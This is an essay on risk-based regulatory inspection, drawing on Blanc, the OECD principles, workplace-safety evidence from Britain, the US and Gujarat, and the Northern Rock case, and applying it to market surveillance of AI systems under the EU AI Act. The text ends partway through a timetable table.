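# Risk-based inspection and enforcement as a model for AI market surveillance

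## What risk-based inspection is and the reasoning behind it

In risk-based inspection, regulators estimate how much harm a business or product could do and use the estimate to decide whom to inspect, what to check and how firmly to respond to violations. Workplace safety, food and environmental agencies have adopted versions of it, to very different degrees.

Risk-based inspection starts from the fact that no inspectorate has the staff to check every business against every rule, so each has to select. Blanc (2016), in *From chasing violations to managing risks*, describes what happens when an agency has no risk plan. If it tries to visit every business, each visit is so short that it is close to useless, and the inspector still has to choose which rules to check. If it selects at random, every business has the same chance of inspection, but a stationery shop gets as much attention as a chemical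 plant. If it selects on some other basis, that basis tends to be the inspectors' convenience, a number of fines that makes the agency look good, or bribes. Blanc calls this "selective by default". This leaves the question of how an agency should select.

Market surveillance is the inspection of products already on the market. The public bodies that do this, called market surveillance authorities, can have products corrected, withdrawn or recalled. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to name at least one such authority for AI, which extends an inspection method used in factories and kitchens to software.

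### Blanc and the OECD principles

In a 2018 book based on his 2016 Leiden dissertation, Florentin Blanc argues that inspectorates get better results when they concentrate on the largest risks and help willing firms comply. Blanc, who has worked with inspectorates in several former Soviet countries, disputes the common belief that businesses obey rules only under threat of punishment. He supports his argument partly by comparing countries, chiefly on workplace safety in Britain, Germany and France, but he does not claim decisive proof.

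He also had a hand in the standard international guidance. Daniel Trnka, an analyst at the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that issues policy advice), prepared the OECD's *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014) in co-operation with Blanc, then a consultant. The guidance and the book are therefore not independent witnesses, and agreement between them should not count twice. Nor does the guidance bind anyone. It consists of eleven principles:

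1. Evidence-based enforcement: decide what to inspect from data, and evaluate the results.
2. Selectivity: leave enforcement to markets, private parties and courts where they can manage it.
3. Risk focus and proportionality: match visits and sanctions to the level of risk.
4. Responsive regulation: adjust the response to the firm's behaviour.
5. Long-term vision: adopt a stable policy with clear objectives.
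6. Co-ordination and consolidation: remove overlaps between inspectorates.
7. Transparent governance: keep enforcement free of political influence.
8. Information integration: share data between agencies.
9. Clear and fair process: publish the rights and duties of officials and firms.
10. Compliance promotion: offer guidance, toolkits and checklists.
11. Professionalism: train inspectors in inspection itself as well as in their technical field.

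In 2018 the OECD turned the list into a checklist for governments, the *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections Toolkit*, and added a "reality check" on whether the system achieves its goals, such as safety and health.

The OECD uses "selectivity" to mean deciding whether a rule needs inspectors at all. Before a government assigns staff, the OECD wants it to ask whether a breach would do irreversible harm or more damage than the firm could ever pay for, and whether insurance, private certifiers or lawsuits could replace inspections. If the harm is repairable and the alternatives work, the rule doesn't need inspectors. If the possible harm is very low, the OECD would generally assign none, even while the rule remains in force. It concedes that judges may lack technical expertise and that a firm may prefer clear guidance from an inspector to a long wait for a ruling. Often a mixture is sensible,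 with private certification as the first check and state enforcement as the backup.

### Risk as likely harm

Everything else depends on what "risk" means. The OECD defines it as the likelihood of a harmful event combined with the magnitude of the damage, and magnitude in turn covers how severe the harm is for each person and how many people it reaches. The simplest way to combine these is to multiply:

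risk = probability × severity × number of people affected

Many agencies use a grid of likelihood against magnitude instead of a product, but the idea is the same. The OECD makes two additions. An event with a tiny probability still belongs in the top category if the damage would be extreme and mostly beyond repair. And inspectorates should consider whether the harm could jeopardise human rights, for which there is no obvious unit of severity. (The AI Act's "high-risk" label is something else again, a legal class rather than a measured level.)

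In an invented example, an inspector visits two workplaces. The first, a small joinery workshop, has twelve violations, including unsigned training records, a faded sign and an accident log in the wrong format. Together they create a 2 in 100 chance each year of one minor injury. If a minor injury scores 1, the workshop's risk is 0.02 × 1 × 1 = 0.02. The second, a warehouse, has its paperwork in order and a single violation, a chained emergency exit. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire in which 20 people would die because they could not use that exit. If each death scores 100, the warehouse's risk is 0.001 × 100 × 20 = 2, a hundred times the workshop's.

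An inspectorate that prioritises by number of violations ranks the workshop first, by twelve to one, and returns sooner because it is more likely to find violations there. An inspectorate that manages risk goes to the warehouse, has the chain removed the same day, and gives the joiner a list of violations to fix and a deadline. The inputs are rough estimates, and the score of 100 is a value judgement about whether a death is as bad as a hundred cut fingers or ten thousand. But the ranking holds even if the estimates are far off, because the fire would have to be a hundred times less likely for the two premises to pose equal risk.

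In the former Soviet countries where Blanc worked, inspectorates told to become "risk-based" usually made the mistake of defining high risk as a high chance of breaking rules. They therefore rated small shops and cafés as the most dangerous businesses, since these have the least expertise and commit minor infractions most often. Standards agencies in Ukraine and Kazakhstan classed the vast majority of goods as high-risk, whether or not anyone had ever recorded an injury from them. Kyrgyzstan classed hairdressers as high-risk because of old Soviet rules, without any health statistics to support the decision.

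### From a score to a visit

The OECD's 2018 Toolkit lists four factors that should determine how inspections are targeted: the intrinsic risk of the activity, the scale of operations, any special vulnerability (such as a site near a school or a product for the sick), and the firm's track record. Planners do not need sophisticated statistics to apply them. In the procedure that Blanc describes, a group of scientists and practitioners assigns points to each factor and sets thresholds for low, medium and high risk. They then try the scheme on real establishments and adjust it where the results are absurd. The results should form a pyramid, with few businesses in the high-risk group, because a category that contains nearly every business would not help planners decide where to send inspectors. Planners set the visit frequency for the high-risk group first, then divide the remaining staff time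 among the other groups.

Most visits should be proactive, planned by the authority itself, and only a minority should be reactive, following a complaint or an incident. The reason is that complaints are a poor guide to danger, and Blanc gives examples from several fields. German labour inspectors reported receiving many complaints from competitors who hid their identity. Private complaints about the environment tend to be about nuisances such as noise rather than serious pollution. At Lithuania's market surveillance inspectorate, more than half of all inspections were reactive, and the vast majority of complaints were trivial or concerned matters that no law regulated.

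The OECD rules out "one complaint, one inspection". An agency that visits after every complaint lets whoever complains most set its schedule. Staff should ask whether the complaint points to an actual violation, how well the complainant substantiates it, how serious the danger would be, and whether others have reported the same thing. Some complaints then get a polite reply, some go into the firm's risk profile, and a few trigger an emergency visit. This filter can fail when only insiders can see a hazard, because the authority may receive just one poorly documented message about it.

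Regulators should still inspect some low-risk firms. The OECD's approach includes a base level of inspection, partly for credibility. In its 2014 guidance, the OECD reports that compliance can fall markedly when the share of firms visited each year becomes vanishingly small. It gives less than 1% as an example but sets no general threshold. Officials also learn what is new in a market from occasional visits, and a few random visits let them check whether the "low-risk" label is still right.

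Once on site, inspectors should match their response to the danger. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has the most detailed scheme for doing so that Blanc knows of. The inspector first judges the actual risk, then compares it with the risk that would remain if the business did what the law requires. The difference is the "risk gap". If the gap is wide and the legal standard is clear and specific, the inspector initially expects to take firm action. The inspector then adjusts that expectation for the business's history, whether it broke the rule deliberately for gain, and the wider public interest.

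The adjustment for behaviour comes from responsive regulation, an approach that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite formalised in 1992. The regulator begins with advice and persuasion and moves up to sanctions if the firm does not co-operate. In the OECD's version, a firm with a good record gets fewer visits and, for most violations, a warning or an improvement notice first. A new firm gets a chance to put things right. A repeat offender gets more visits and no leniency. Neither a good record nor being new protects a firm that has created a grave and immediate hazard. Penalties at the top of the scale must also exceed what the firm gained from the violation, or the worst operators will keep breaking the rules.

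The logic resembles a repeated game in which each side answers co-operation with co-operation. Blanc and Faure (2018), in *Smart Enforcement*, cite a 1988 model by the economist W. Harrington in which an agency raises compliance just by sorting firms into good and bad groups by past performance and treating the bad group more harshly. They also warn against relying on friendliness alone, because powerful firms can capture an agency that only negotiates. Research on Danish environmental enforcement found a soft form of capture in some cases.

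### Why firms comply

These rules rest on a theory of why anyone obeys a regulation. In the older and simpler account, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, a firm compares what it would gain by breaking a rule with the sanction multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the fine is €1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, the expected cost is €100, and a firm that stands to gain more than that will break the rule. On this view, an inspectorate can increase compliance through more inspections or bigger fines, and in the basic model the two are interchangeable.

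Blanc thinks this captures one motive among several. He groups the foundations of compliance under four heads:

- Capacity: whether the firm knows and understands the rule, and can afford to follow it.
- Economic incentives: deterrence, but also the reputation or productivity that compliance may bring.
- Social norms: what other firms in the trade do and think right.
- Legitimacy: whether the firm regards the authority as entitled to obedience, which depends heavily on whether inspectors treat people fairly and listen to them.

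Food inspectors in Westminster, London, found frequent violations in Chinatown restaurants, and repeated inspections did not reduce them. The chefs mostly spoke little English, did not know the local rules and changed jobs often. The loss of face from a bad inspection made them, if anything, less likely to comply. A larger fine, the obvious remedy in Becker's model, would not have taught them the rules. The authority switched to training, in the chefs' own language where possible.

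Blanc treats capacity as the foundation of compliance, social conformity and legitimacy as strong motives, and deterrence as generally weaker, though powerful for some firms and in some circumstances. He draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that deterrence tends to have small effects and that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. This is a problem for regulators, because making punishment more certain costs more than making it more severe. Blanc also points out that the chance of a penalty is often too small for fear to explain why most people comply most of the time.

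The evidence for this is moderately solid. Blanc regards none of the studies as fully conclusive and presents his four categories as a practical aid, not a scientific classification. Most of the research on fair treatment concerns citizens dealing with police and courts, and a large company with a compliance department may respond differently. But the practical consequence doesn't depend on the exact weight of each category. If petty or overbearing visits reduce compliance through lost goodwill more than they increase it through fear, extra inspections can lower compliance overall. Targeting by risk reduces that danger because it mostly leaves willing, low-risk firms alone.

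### Open and hidden discretion

If a regulator announces that it will visit some firms rarely and overlook some violations, people can object that the law applies to everyone. The legal scholar Karen Yeung makes a similar objection to responsive regulation. She argues that this approach focuses on a firm's future compliance instead of the seriousness of what it did, so two firms with the same violation can be treated differently, which is neither proportionate nor consistent.

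Blanc has two answers. The first is to base responsiveness on risk, so that the danger the violation creates sets the response and the firm's behaviour is one consideration among others. The second is that equal treatment does not exist now. Even when an agency claims to enforce every rule, its inspectors decide which ones matter, and an inspector can always fail to notice something. Blanc cites a 1972 account of American agriculture inspectors whose department gave them no guidance on which rules to enforce, because it felt obliged to maintain the myth that it enforced them all. These inspectors had as much discretion as any, but nobody outside could see or challenge how they used it.

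If the agency publishes its criteria, a firm can ask why it received a prohibition notice when a neighbour received a letter, and ministers and parliament can ask whether the criteria reduced harm. Blanc argues that this makes open discretion more legitimate than hidden discretion. The argument is good where the law leaves room for choice, but it applies less easily in Germany and countries with similar traditions, where the principle of legality means that authorities are supposed to pursue every violation equally. Blanc accepts this but notes that in practice they do not. The OECD therefore recommends that legislation explicitly allow risk-based selection, and preferably require it.

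### The objections of Black and Baldwin

Julia Black and Robert Baldwin have studied closely how regulators build risk-based schemes. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) sets out limits of the method as well as strengths. Blanc quotes their doubts and replies to them.

Their first doubt is about data. Some harmful events are too rare to yield a reliable probability, and some uncertainties cannot be given a probability at all. Baldwin had earlier pointed out that governments want inspectorates to target better while asking firms for less information, and that gathering the information independently could be hugely expensive.

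Blanc concedes that a purely statistical ranking is not feasible for most inspectorates, and that even rich EU states often keep their records in incompatible systems. But he thinks critics overstate the problem. He argues that expert scoring works tolerably without complete data, and that inspectorates already collect a great deal on every visit but fail to file it usefully or share it. The firms most likely to break the rules are also the least likely to report truthfully, so regulators lose less information from lighter reporting duties than Baldwin fears. Above all, Blanc wants critics to compare an imperfect score with what it replaces, which is often an inspector's hunch.

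This reply is persuasive for kitchens and building sites, where the hazards are familiar, experts tend to agree on the main factors, and the authority mostly knows which premises exist. It depends on those conditions, and Blanc claims only that it holds for "a number of inspection functions". An authority that starts with no visit records and no list of whom it supervises does not meet them, so it cannot rely on the same conclusion.

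The second doubt is that small risks add up. Black and Baldwin observe that one type of minor failure, repeated across many firms, can have a huge cumulative effect that a ranking of individual firms will miss. Blanc replies that in the cases he saw, inspectorates were spending heavily on plainly petty problems. That may well be true, but it does not answer the objection. His own definition of risk offers a better answer. If the number of people affected includes everyone exposed to the same fault, and not just one firm's customers, a small defect in a very common product can score high. The agency then has to assess problems as well as premises, which is roughly what the regulatory scholar Malcolm Sparrow recommends when he tells regulators to organise their work around specific harms.

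Another difficulty is that the scoring relies on past data. A track record shows how a firm behaved under old conditions, and an agency that inspects only the places its model rates as high-risk will gather little evidence that the model is wrong. The OECD proposes regular updates, early-warning indicators and, every few years, a survey of a random sample of firms. These precautions are sensible, but each takes staff time away from the inspections that the ranking prioritizes.

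None of them helps much with a hazard too new to have a record. Blanc would let the regulator give such a hazard a higher rating as a precaution, because so little is known about it. His example is virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals. In 2002 a European court relied on the precautionary principle in ruling against its maker, Pfizer, a decision that a prominent risk scholar thought excessive. Twelve years later the drug was on an American list of antimicrobials to be voluntarily withdrawn from use in food animals.

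## Evidence from workplaces, factories and banks

Inspectors who do their job well go to dangerous places, so the businesses they visit most often tend to have the most accidents. Simply counting accidents would therefore make inspections look harmful. Researchers have several ways around this problem. A comparison of whole countries can show whether a low death rate is possible with few inspections, but not what causes it. If a lottery decides which firms inspectors visit, researchers can measure the effect of a visit. An inquiry into a single failure can show how a risk-based scheme breaks down, but not how often such failures happen.

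### Britain, Germany and France

Blanc compares workplace safety in Britain and Germany, using fatal accidents as his measure because employers can conceal an injury more easily than a death. Romania, for example, records non-fatal injuries at less than a thirtieth of the EU average rate, but has the highest workplace death rate in the EU.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections in 2013 | 116,900 | 842,108 |
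| Deaths per 100,000 workers, 2008–2013 average, traffic excluded | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Deaths per 100,000 workers, 2008–2013 average, traffic included | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| Deaths per 100,000 workers, 2013 only, traffic included | 2.05 | 1.29 |

Germany has 1.37 times as many people in work as Britain. After adjusting for that, Blanc finds that German inspectors made 5.3 times as many visits as British ones in 2013, up from about three times as many in 2006.

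The British count is uncertain. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) no longer publishes a total, so Blanc extrapolated its 30,000 visits from partial data. Local authorities made the other 86,900 visits, according to an official estimate based on returns from about 87% of authorities. This uncertainty hardly affects the comparison, because the two rates would be equal only if Blanc had missed more than four in five British inspections.

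The choice of which deaths to count matters much more. The British death rate is 29% below the German one when traffic accidents are excluded, but only 5% below on average when they are included. In 2013 the British rate including traffic accidents was about 60% higher, although the EU's statistics office noted a break in the British data that year. Blanc thinks the difference traffic accidents make supports his case, because the police rather than safety inspectors investigate road accidents in Britain, so Britain does best in the area where its inspectors work. That is a fair inference, but British jobs may also involve more driving, as Blanc acknowledges.

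Even if Britain's workplaces are safer, targeting may not be the reason. British inspectors can issue notices that appear on a public register, and Germany, unlike Britain, has no corporate criminal liability. The HSE also publishes plain guidance on a single website, while German firms have to search several federal and state ones. The best evidence for targeting comes from Tilindyte's 2012 comparison of the two systems, cited by Blanc. The HSE's field inspectors made 12–13% as many visits as Germany's state inspectors but issued 55–66% as many formal notices, or roughly four to five times as many per visit. The HSE's inspectors may have been visiting the right places, or German inspectors may have seen the same problems and preferred not to act formally.

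France's rate of workplace deaths, excluding traffic accidents, was about four times Britain's, despite far more inspections and a more adversarial style. Blanc repeated the three-country comparison in *Tools for Effective Regulation* (2018) and again found the best results in the country with the fewest inspections. However, French inspectors also enforce the rest of employment law, so they don't spend all their time on safety.

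Blanc concedes most of these weaknesses. He picked the countries because he knew their systems and could get the data, he looked only at deaths, and he accepts that the differences may have other causes. He also mentions that someone could read his figures as a sign that inspections have no effect on safety. He considers that reading excessive, but his comparison can't rule it out. The comparison does show that a country can have a low death rate without inspecting very often.

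Blanc also compares several post-Soviet countries before and after they moved towards risk-based inspection and reports results consistent with the British case. Comparing each country with itself rules out permanent differences between countries as an explanation, but not other changes that happened at the same time.

### The dispute over Britain

Some British critics see the fall in inspections as a retreat. The criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte argued in 2008 that the state was decriminalising death and injury at work, and in 2010 they called the fall "regulatory surrender". Almond and Esbester (2018), in *Regulatory inspection and the changing legitimacy of health and safety*, report 481,000 inspections in 1975 and 246,000 in 1985. In 2013–14 the HSE inspected 23,470 premises. It had 1,625 inspectors in 2002 and 1,038 in March 2015.

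Blanc replies that enforcement did not collapse along with visits. Prosecutions fell until 2006 but then held at 500 to 600 a year, and the number of formal notices rose and fell under different governments without a lasting decline. He also points out that Tombs and Whyte show no trend in deaths and make no comparison with stricter countries. They add road deaths to the official total, which makes the problem look bigger but doesn't show it is getting worse.

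Blanc concedes that inspectors prosecute less often than they used to, that the HSE has deliberately made its inspection totals hard to find, and that leaving out road deaths makes the British record look better. He still has better evidence that enforcement did not collapse than his critics have that it did. It is harder to say whether the cuts were harmless, because Germany partly caught up with Britain over these years and nobody knows how many British workers would have died if there had been more inspectors.

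Almond and Esbester add that the meaning of "risk-based" has changed. In 1972 a government committee wanted inspectors to concentrate on serious problems and help firms manage their own safety. By 2005 a review led by Philip Hampton was treating inspection largely as an administrative cost. Hampton praised the HSE's targeting, but the government still pushed the HSE to inspect less, and its inspection rate halved between 2004 and 2007. A government can therefore use the language of risk to justify savings it wants for other reasons, and a fall in inspections does not prove that an agency has become better at choosing what to inspect.

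By Blanc's own account, reactive visits then grew as a share of inspections, even though the policy was supposed to be about prevention. The government wanted local authorities to cut inspections by at least a third, and under a 2013 code they were to keep proactive visits for high-risk premises or places where they had specific grounds for concern. Proactive visits fell from 60% of local authority inspections in 2009–10 to 8% in 2013–14, while reactive visits rose from about 30% to 45%, and nearly a fifth of authorities made no inspections at all. Some of this change was relabelling, since visits recorded as "other" rose from 9% to 47% and many of those gave advice much as before. Inspections of higher-risk premises also stayed fairly constant, while those of lower-risk premises more than halved.

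An older problem came from how inspections were divided. The HSE covers factories and other workplaces traditionally seen as high-risk, and local authorities cover the rest, a split that has barely changed since the early 1960s. Each ranked its own premises by risk and inspected the riskiest first. A 2008 government review found that the premises at the top of the local authorities' ranking tended to be less dangerous than those at the bottom of the HSE's. Inspectors therefore kept returning to fairly safe premises while more dangerous ones went unchecked, which became known as the "twin peaks" problem. Better scoring within either body would not have solved it, because neither could send its inspectors to the other's premises.

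The HSE also had trouble keeping its rankings up to date. Its database deleted the records of companies that had not been inspected for seven years, so as visits became rarer, it lost the histories of more companies. Inspectors complained that the information they received did not lead them to enough of the worst sites. An agency that cuts inspections too far loses the data it needs to target the remaining ones.

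### What a random inspection does

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, tested whether inspections have any effect. California randomly selects some firms in high-injury industries for a safety inspection. Inspectors often visit a firm after an unusually bad year, and the next year is usually better whether they come or not. Random selection avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the firm's last year went.

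The researchers compared 409 randomly inspected firms with 409 similar uninspected firms. Injury rates at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval: 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). They found no sign of lost jobs, lost sales or more firms closing. Because the firms were inspected at random, not because of a complaint or a bad record, the inspections are the likeliest explanation for the fall. This answers the doubt left by Blanc's comparison.

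The study was not quite a randomised trial, because the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its names and had to construct a comparison group. They matched firms by industry and region, and included only those with at least ten employees and no inspection in the previous two years. The US Department of Labor, in a review under the same title, rates the causal evidence as "moderate". It accepts that inspections probably caused at least part of the fall, since the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Levine (2012) slightly overstated the strength of the design when he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the analysis was like that of a clinical trial.

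Other evidence was less encouraging. Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues (2013), in *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, reviewed 23 studies and rated the evidence as low or very low quality. One randomised trial with about 1,400 workplaces found no reduction in injuries after an average of 21 months. The reviewers concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but probably not in the short term. Their main long-term figure, a 23% reduction, comes from a study of 818 firms, evidently the Californian one, so it does not independently confirm that study's result.

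A larger test came from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). From 1999 to 2014, OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates in its annual survey. If a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect and software picked that many at random. This time the researchers knew which workplaces had been in the draw but were not picked. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those requiring time off work) over five years, a 9% reduction.

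The 9% may be too high. In *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, Arnold Ventures reports the same project's result under the analysis plan the researchers had registered in advance. An inspection prevented 0.8 injuries over four years, a 4% reduction that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, calls this "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence". The two figures cover different periods. Unlike the 9%, the 4% also makes no allowance for workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected later, so it probably understates the effect. Given these results and the Californian one, inspections seem likely to prevent injuries, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

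All the workplaces in the federal lottery were already dangerous. Those on OSHA's main list had more than five times the average injury rate for American private firms, so we can infer little from the result about how inspections would affect an ordinary office.

### Predicted harm and preventable harm

An average effect doesn't tell an agency where to send its inspectors. For that, it needs to know how the effect varies between workplaces. Let Y(0) be the number of injuries that a workplace would have without an inspection, and Y(1) the number with one. Risk-based targeting usually ranks workplaces by predicted harm, Y(0). But the benefit of a visit is the harm that it prevents:

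injuries prevented = Y(0) − Y(1)

In an invented example, a foundry would have 20 injuries without an inspection and 19 with one, because most of its hazards are hard to remove. A warehouse would have 12 injuries without an inspection and 8 with one, because an inspector would notice that its conveyor belts have no guards. The foundry is more dangerous, but a visit to the warehouse would prevent four times as many injuries.

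Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate both quantities. They trained their models on a random half of the lottery data and tested them on the other half, repeating this 250 times with different splits. They then calculated what would have happened if OSHA had made the same number of inspections at different workplaces. OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well.

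So the distinction between predicted and preventable harm, though correct in principle, made little difference in this case. OSHA's main problem was that it measured harm badly. Its 2008 list, for example, relied on injuries from 2006. It also ranked workplaces by injuries per 100 workers, while the models predicted total injuries. A large site with a moderate rate can have many more injuries than a small site with a very high one.

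Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) estimate in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* that the new targeting could mean up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over a decade, a gain worth nearly $1 billion. The 2023 paper's figure of up to $850 million is closer to their own calculation, which values a serious injury at about $53,500 and so puts 16,000 injuries at about $856 million. Both figures come from a simulation, and OSHA has not tried the new targeting. The researchers could check their injury predictions against what happened, and the predictions were good, explaining about 70% of the variation between workplaces. They couldn't check the predicted benefit for any single workplace this way, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection.

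Ranking firms by preventable harm would also move those that ignore inspectors down the list, because visiting them achieves little. Under responsive regulation, these firms should instead get more visits and heavier penalties. Ranking purely by expected benefit would therefore reward firms for ignoring inspectors, and they might eventually notice. Ranking by predicted harm avoids this problem and, at least in OSHA's case, prevents almost as much harm.

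### Official judgement in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested the judgement of officials, whereas the American studies tested lotteries and statistical models. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and a sample of 960 industrial plants. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group, but the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing the plants itself.

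The plants that received the additional inspections complied only slightly more than the others. The researchers think this is because inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the random visits than on the visits that officials chose. The regulator kept its heaviest penalties for extreme cases, so a moderate polluter had little to fear from one more inspection.

The researchers built a model of how the regulator chooses plants, and used the experiment to estimate its main parameters, to separate the effect of more inspections from the effect of losing discretion. In the model, half the plants get less than one visit a year, while those that officials expect to be the dirtiest may get ten. Visits that officials choose reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. This threefold figure depends on the model's assumptions, whereas the weak effect of the extra visits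 comes directly from the experiment.

The Gujarat experiment is the most direct evidence that targeting matters, but it did not test a formal scoring system. The officials relied on what they knew about the plants, which is close to the inspector's hunch that Blanc wants scores to improve on. A score might have done better. Officials with local knowledge can also use their discretion to protect friends or collect bribes, and the result from one regulator cannot show how common that is elsewhere.

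### Northern Rock

Labour inspectorates supervise so many premises that one wrong rating does limited damage, but bank supervisors oversee far fewer firms, with far more at stake in each. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) rated every firm on how likely it was to get into trouble and how much damage that would do, and used the ratings to decide how closely to watch each one. The FSA judged that Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, was unlikely to fail but that its failure would be serious.

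Northern Rock funded its loans mainly by borrowing from financial markets, and much less from savers' deposits. When those markets froze in August 2007, it could no longer raise enough money. In September its customers queued to withdraw their savings, in the first run on a British bank for well over a century. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

*The Supervision of Northern Rock* (2008) is the FSA's internal audit of its own part in this. Supervisors had allowed 36 months between full assessments of the bank, the longest interval the system permitted, and had not drawn up a programme to reduce its risks. They did not press its managers on how the business would cope as market conditions changed. Too few people worked on the bank, their superiors did not check the work properly, and the team made poor use of information the FSA already had. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive,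 acknowledged that the supervision had been unacceptable but said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome.

The FSA failed partly because it carried out risk-based supervision badly, and thin staffing and poor management would damage any system. But the approach itself also contributed. The low estimate of probability helped to justify the long gap between assessments, and that gap made it less likely that anyone would discover the estimate was wrong. The FSA also had almost no data for testing a judgement that a large bank was safe, because it supervised only a few and hardly any had failed, whereas OSHA can compare its predictions with thousands of injuries every year.

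## Applying the method to AI systems under the EU AI Act

The legal texts can show whether EU law allows risk-based inspection of AI systems and whether authorities will have the information and powers to carry it out. They also help to identify the differences between AI systems and factories that matter to an inspector. Evidence from workplaces, factories and banks cannot establish whether the method will work for AI.

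### Two meanings of "risk-based"

EU officials call the AI Act risk-based because it sorts AI systems into classes and attaches duties to each. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four classes. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs or scores exams, must meet detailed requirements. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, and the Act leaves the rest almost unregulated.

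The Act's risk classes determine which rules apply to an AI system, but an inspector also needs to rank individual systems and firms to decide which to examine first. Two CV-sorting tools belong to the same class even if one screens fifty applicants a year for a single shop and the other screens a million for hundreds of employers. Authorities also cannot ignore everything outside the high-risk class. Most AI systems face no specific requirements, but authorities may take measures against any system that presents a risk, under recital 156 of the Act (reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance*).

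In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) quotes a definition of risk-based regulation that includes this second meaning, using risk to prioritise and target enforcement. Ebers also criticises the Act's classes as closed lists that rest on limited empirical evidence. CCIA Europe, a trade body for technology companies, supported the work, and its members would benefit from a narrower high-risk class. But if the criticism is right, it is another reason not to use the class as a score.

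### A legal duty to target

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it has stood since July 2026. Article 74 extends the general EU rules on market surveillance, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), to AI systems. Under Article 11 of that regulation, authorities "shall follow a risk-based approach" when they decide what to check and on what scale. EU law therefore already requires authorities to select their checks by risk, as the OECD recommends. This weakens the objection from the principle of legality.

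Article 11 lists five factors, which only partly match the four in the OECD's Toolkit:

| Article 11 factor | Closest OECD factor | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and non-compliance associated with the product | Intrinsic risk of the activity | Article 11 puts rule-breaking beside danger |
| Activities under the firm's control | Scale of operations | Article 11 does not mention size |
| The firm's past non-compliance | Track record | Almost none |
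| Risk profiling by the authorities that control imports | None | Of little use for software that arrives over the internet |
| Complaints and other information | None | The OECD treats complaints as something to filter |
| None | Special vulnerability | Article 79 of the AI Act partly fills the gap by requiring particular attention to vulnerable groups |

The regulation defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The most important omission from this definition is the number of people affected. An authority that followed it literally could give the same score to the shop's CV tool and the one that screens a million applicants.

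Article 7 of the AI Act contains a better list of criteria for ranking inspections. Before adding a use to the high-risk class, the Commission must consider how widely people use the system, how many people it could harm, whether they can opt out, whether they are in a weak position, and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. Authorities do not have to rank inspections by these criteria, but legislators have already accepted them as measures of the harm that AI can do.

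The AI Act incorporates Article 11, but not Blanc's method or the OECD principles. The evidence for those comes from other fields, and the idea that they would work for AI is an inference from the similarity of the task.

### Information and powers

An authority cannot rank systems that it does not know about. Article 71 sets up an EU database where providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, register high-risk systems intended for the sensitive uses listed in the Act. Public bodies that use these systems must also register, but private companies that use them generally need not. An authority can therefore find a CV-sorting tool in the database but not every employer that uses it, and will have to ask the provider how many people the tool affects.

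Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health and infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights. They normally have 15 days from learning of the incident, ten if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days, so a run of incidents could take up staff time set aside for planned inspections.

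Anyone may also complain under Article 85. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page calls complaints "an essential contribution" to enforcement. This is optimistic, because complaints have been a poor guide to danger in other fields. But the Act requires authorities only to take complaints into account under their own procedures, so they can filter them as the OECD recommends. A larger problem is that people can complain only about what they notice, and a rejected job applicant rarely knows how the software ranked everyone else. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights may see more, because Article 77 lets them obtain documents through the market surveillance authority and request a technical test if those documents are insufficient.

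Providers of high-risk systems must give the market surveillance authority full access to their documentation and their training and testing data, where appropriate through a remote connection. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted other tests or found them insufficient. It can also exercise some of its inspection powers remotely. For example, an inspector could send a hiring tool thousands of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. Checks on AI may therefore cost much less than factory visits, although interpreting the results takes expertise that factory inspectors do not need.

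The Act also treats danger differently from paperwork faults. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to evaluate the system. If it finds a breach, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. Under Article 82, the authority must also have the risk removed when a high-risk system meets every requirement but is still dangerous. For a missing CE mark, the label by which a manufacturer declares conformity, Article 83 lets the authority set the deadline for correction. This arrangement suits risk-proportionate enforcement. Authorities have wide discretion over what they inspect but much less over whether to act on a breach, so they have less room than Britain's HSE to respond with advice alone.

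### The timetable after the Omnibus

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What authorities can check from then on |
|---|---|
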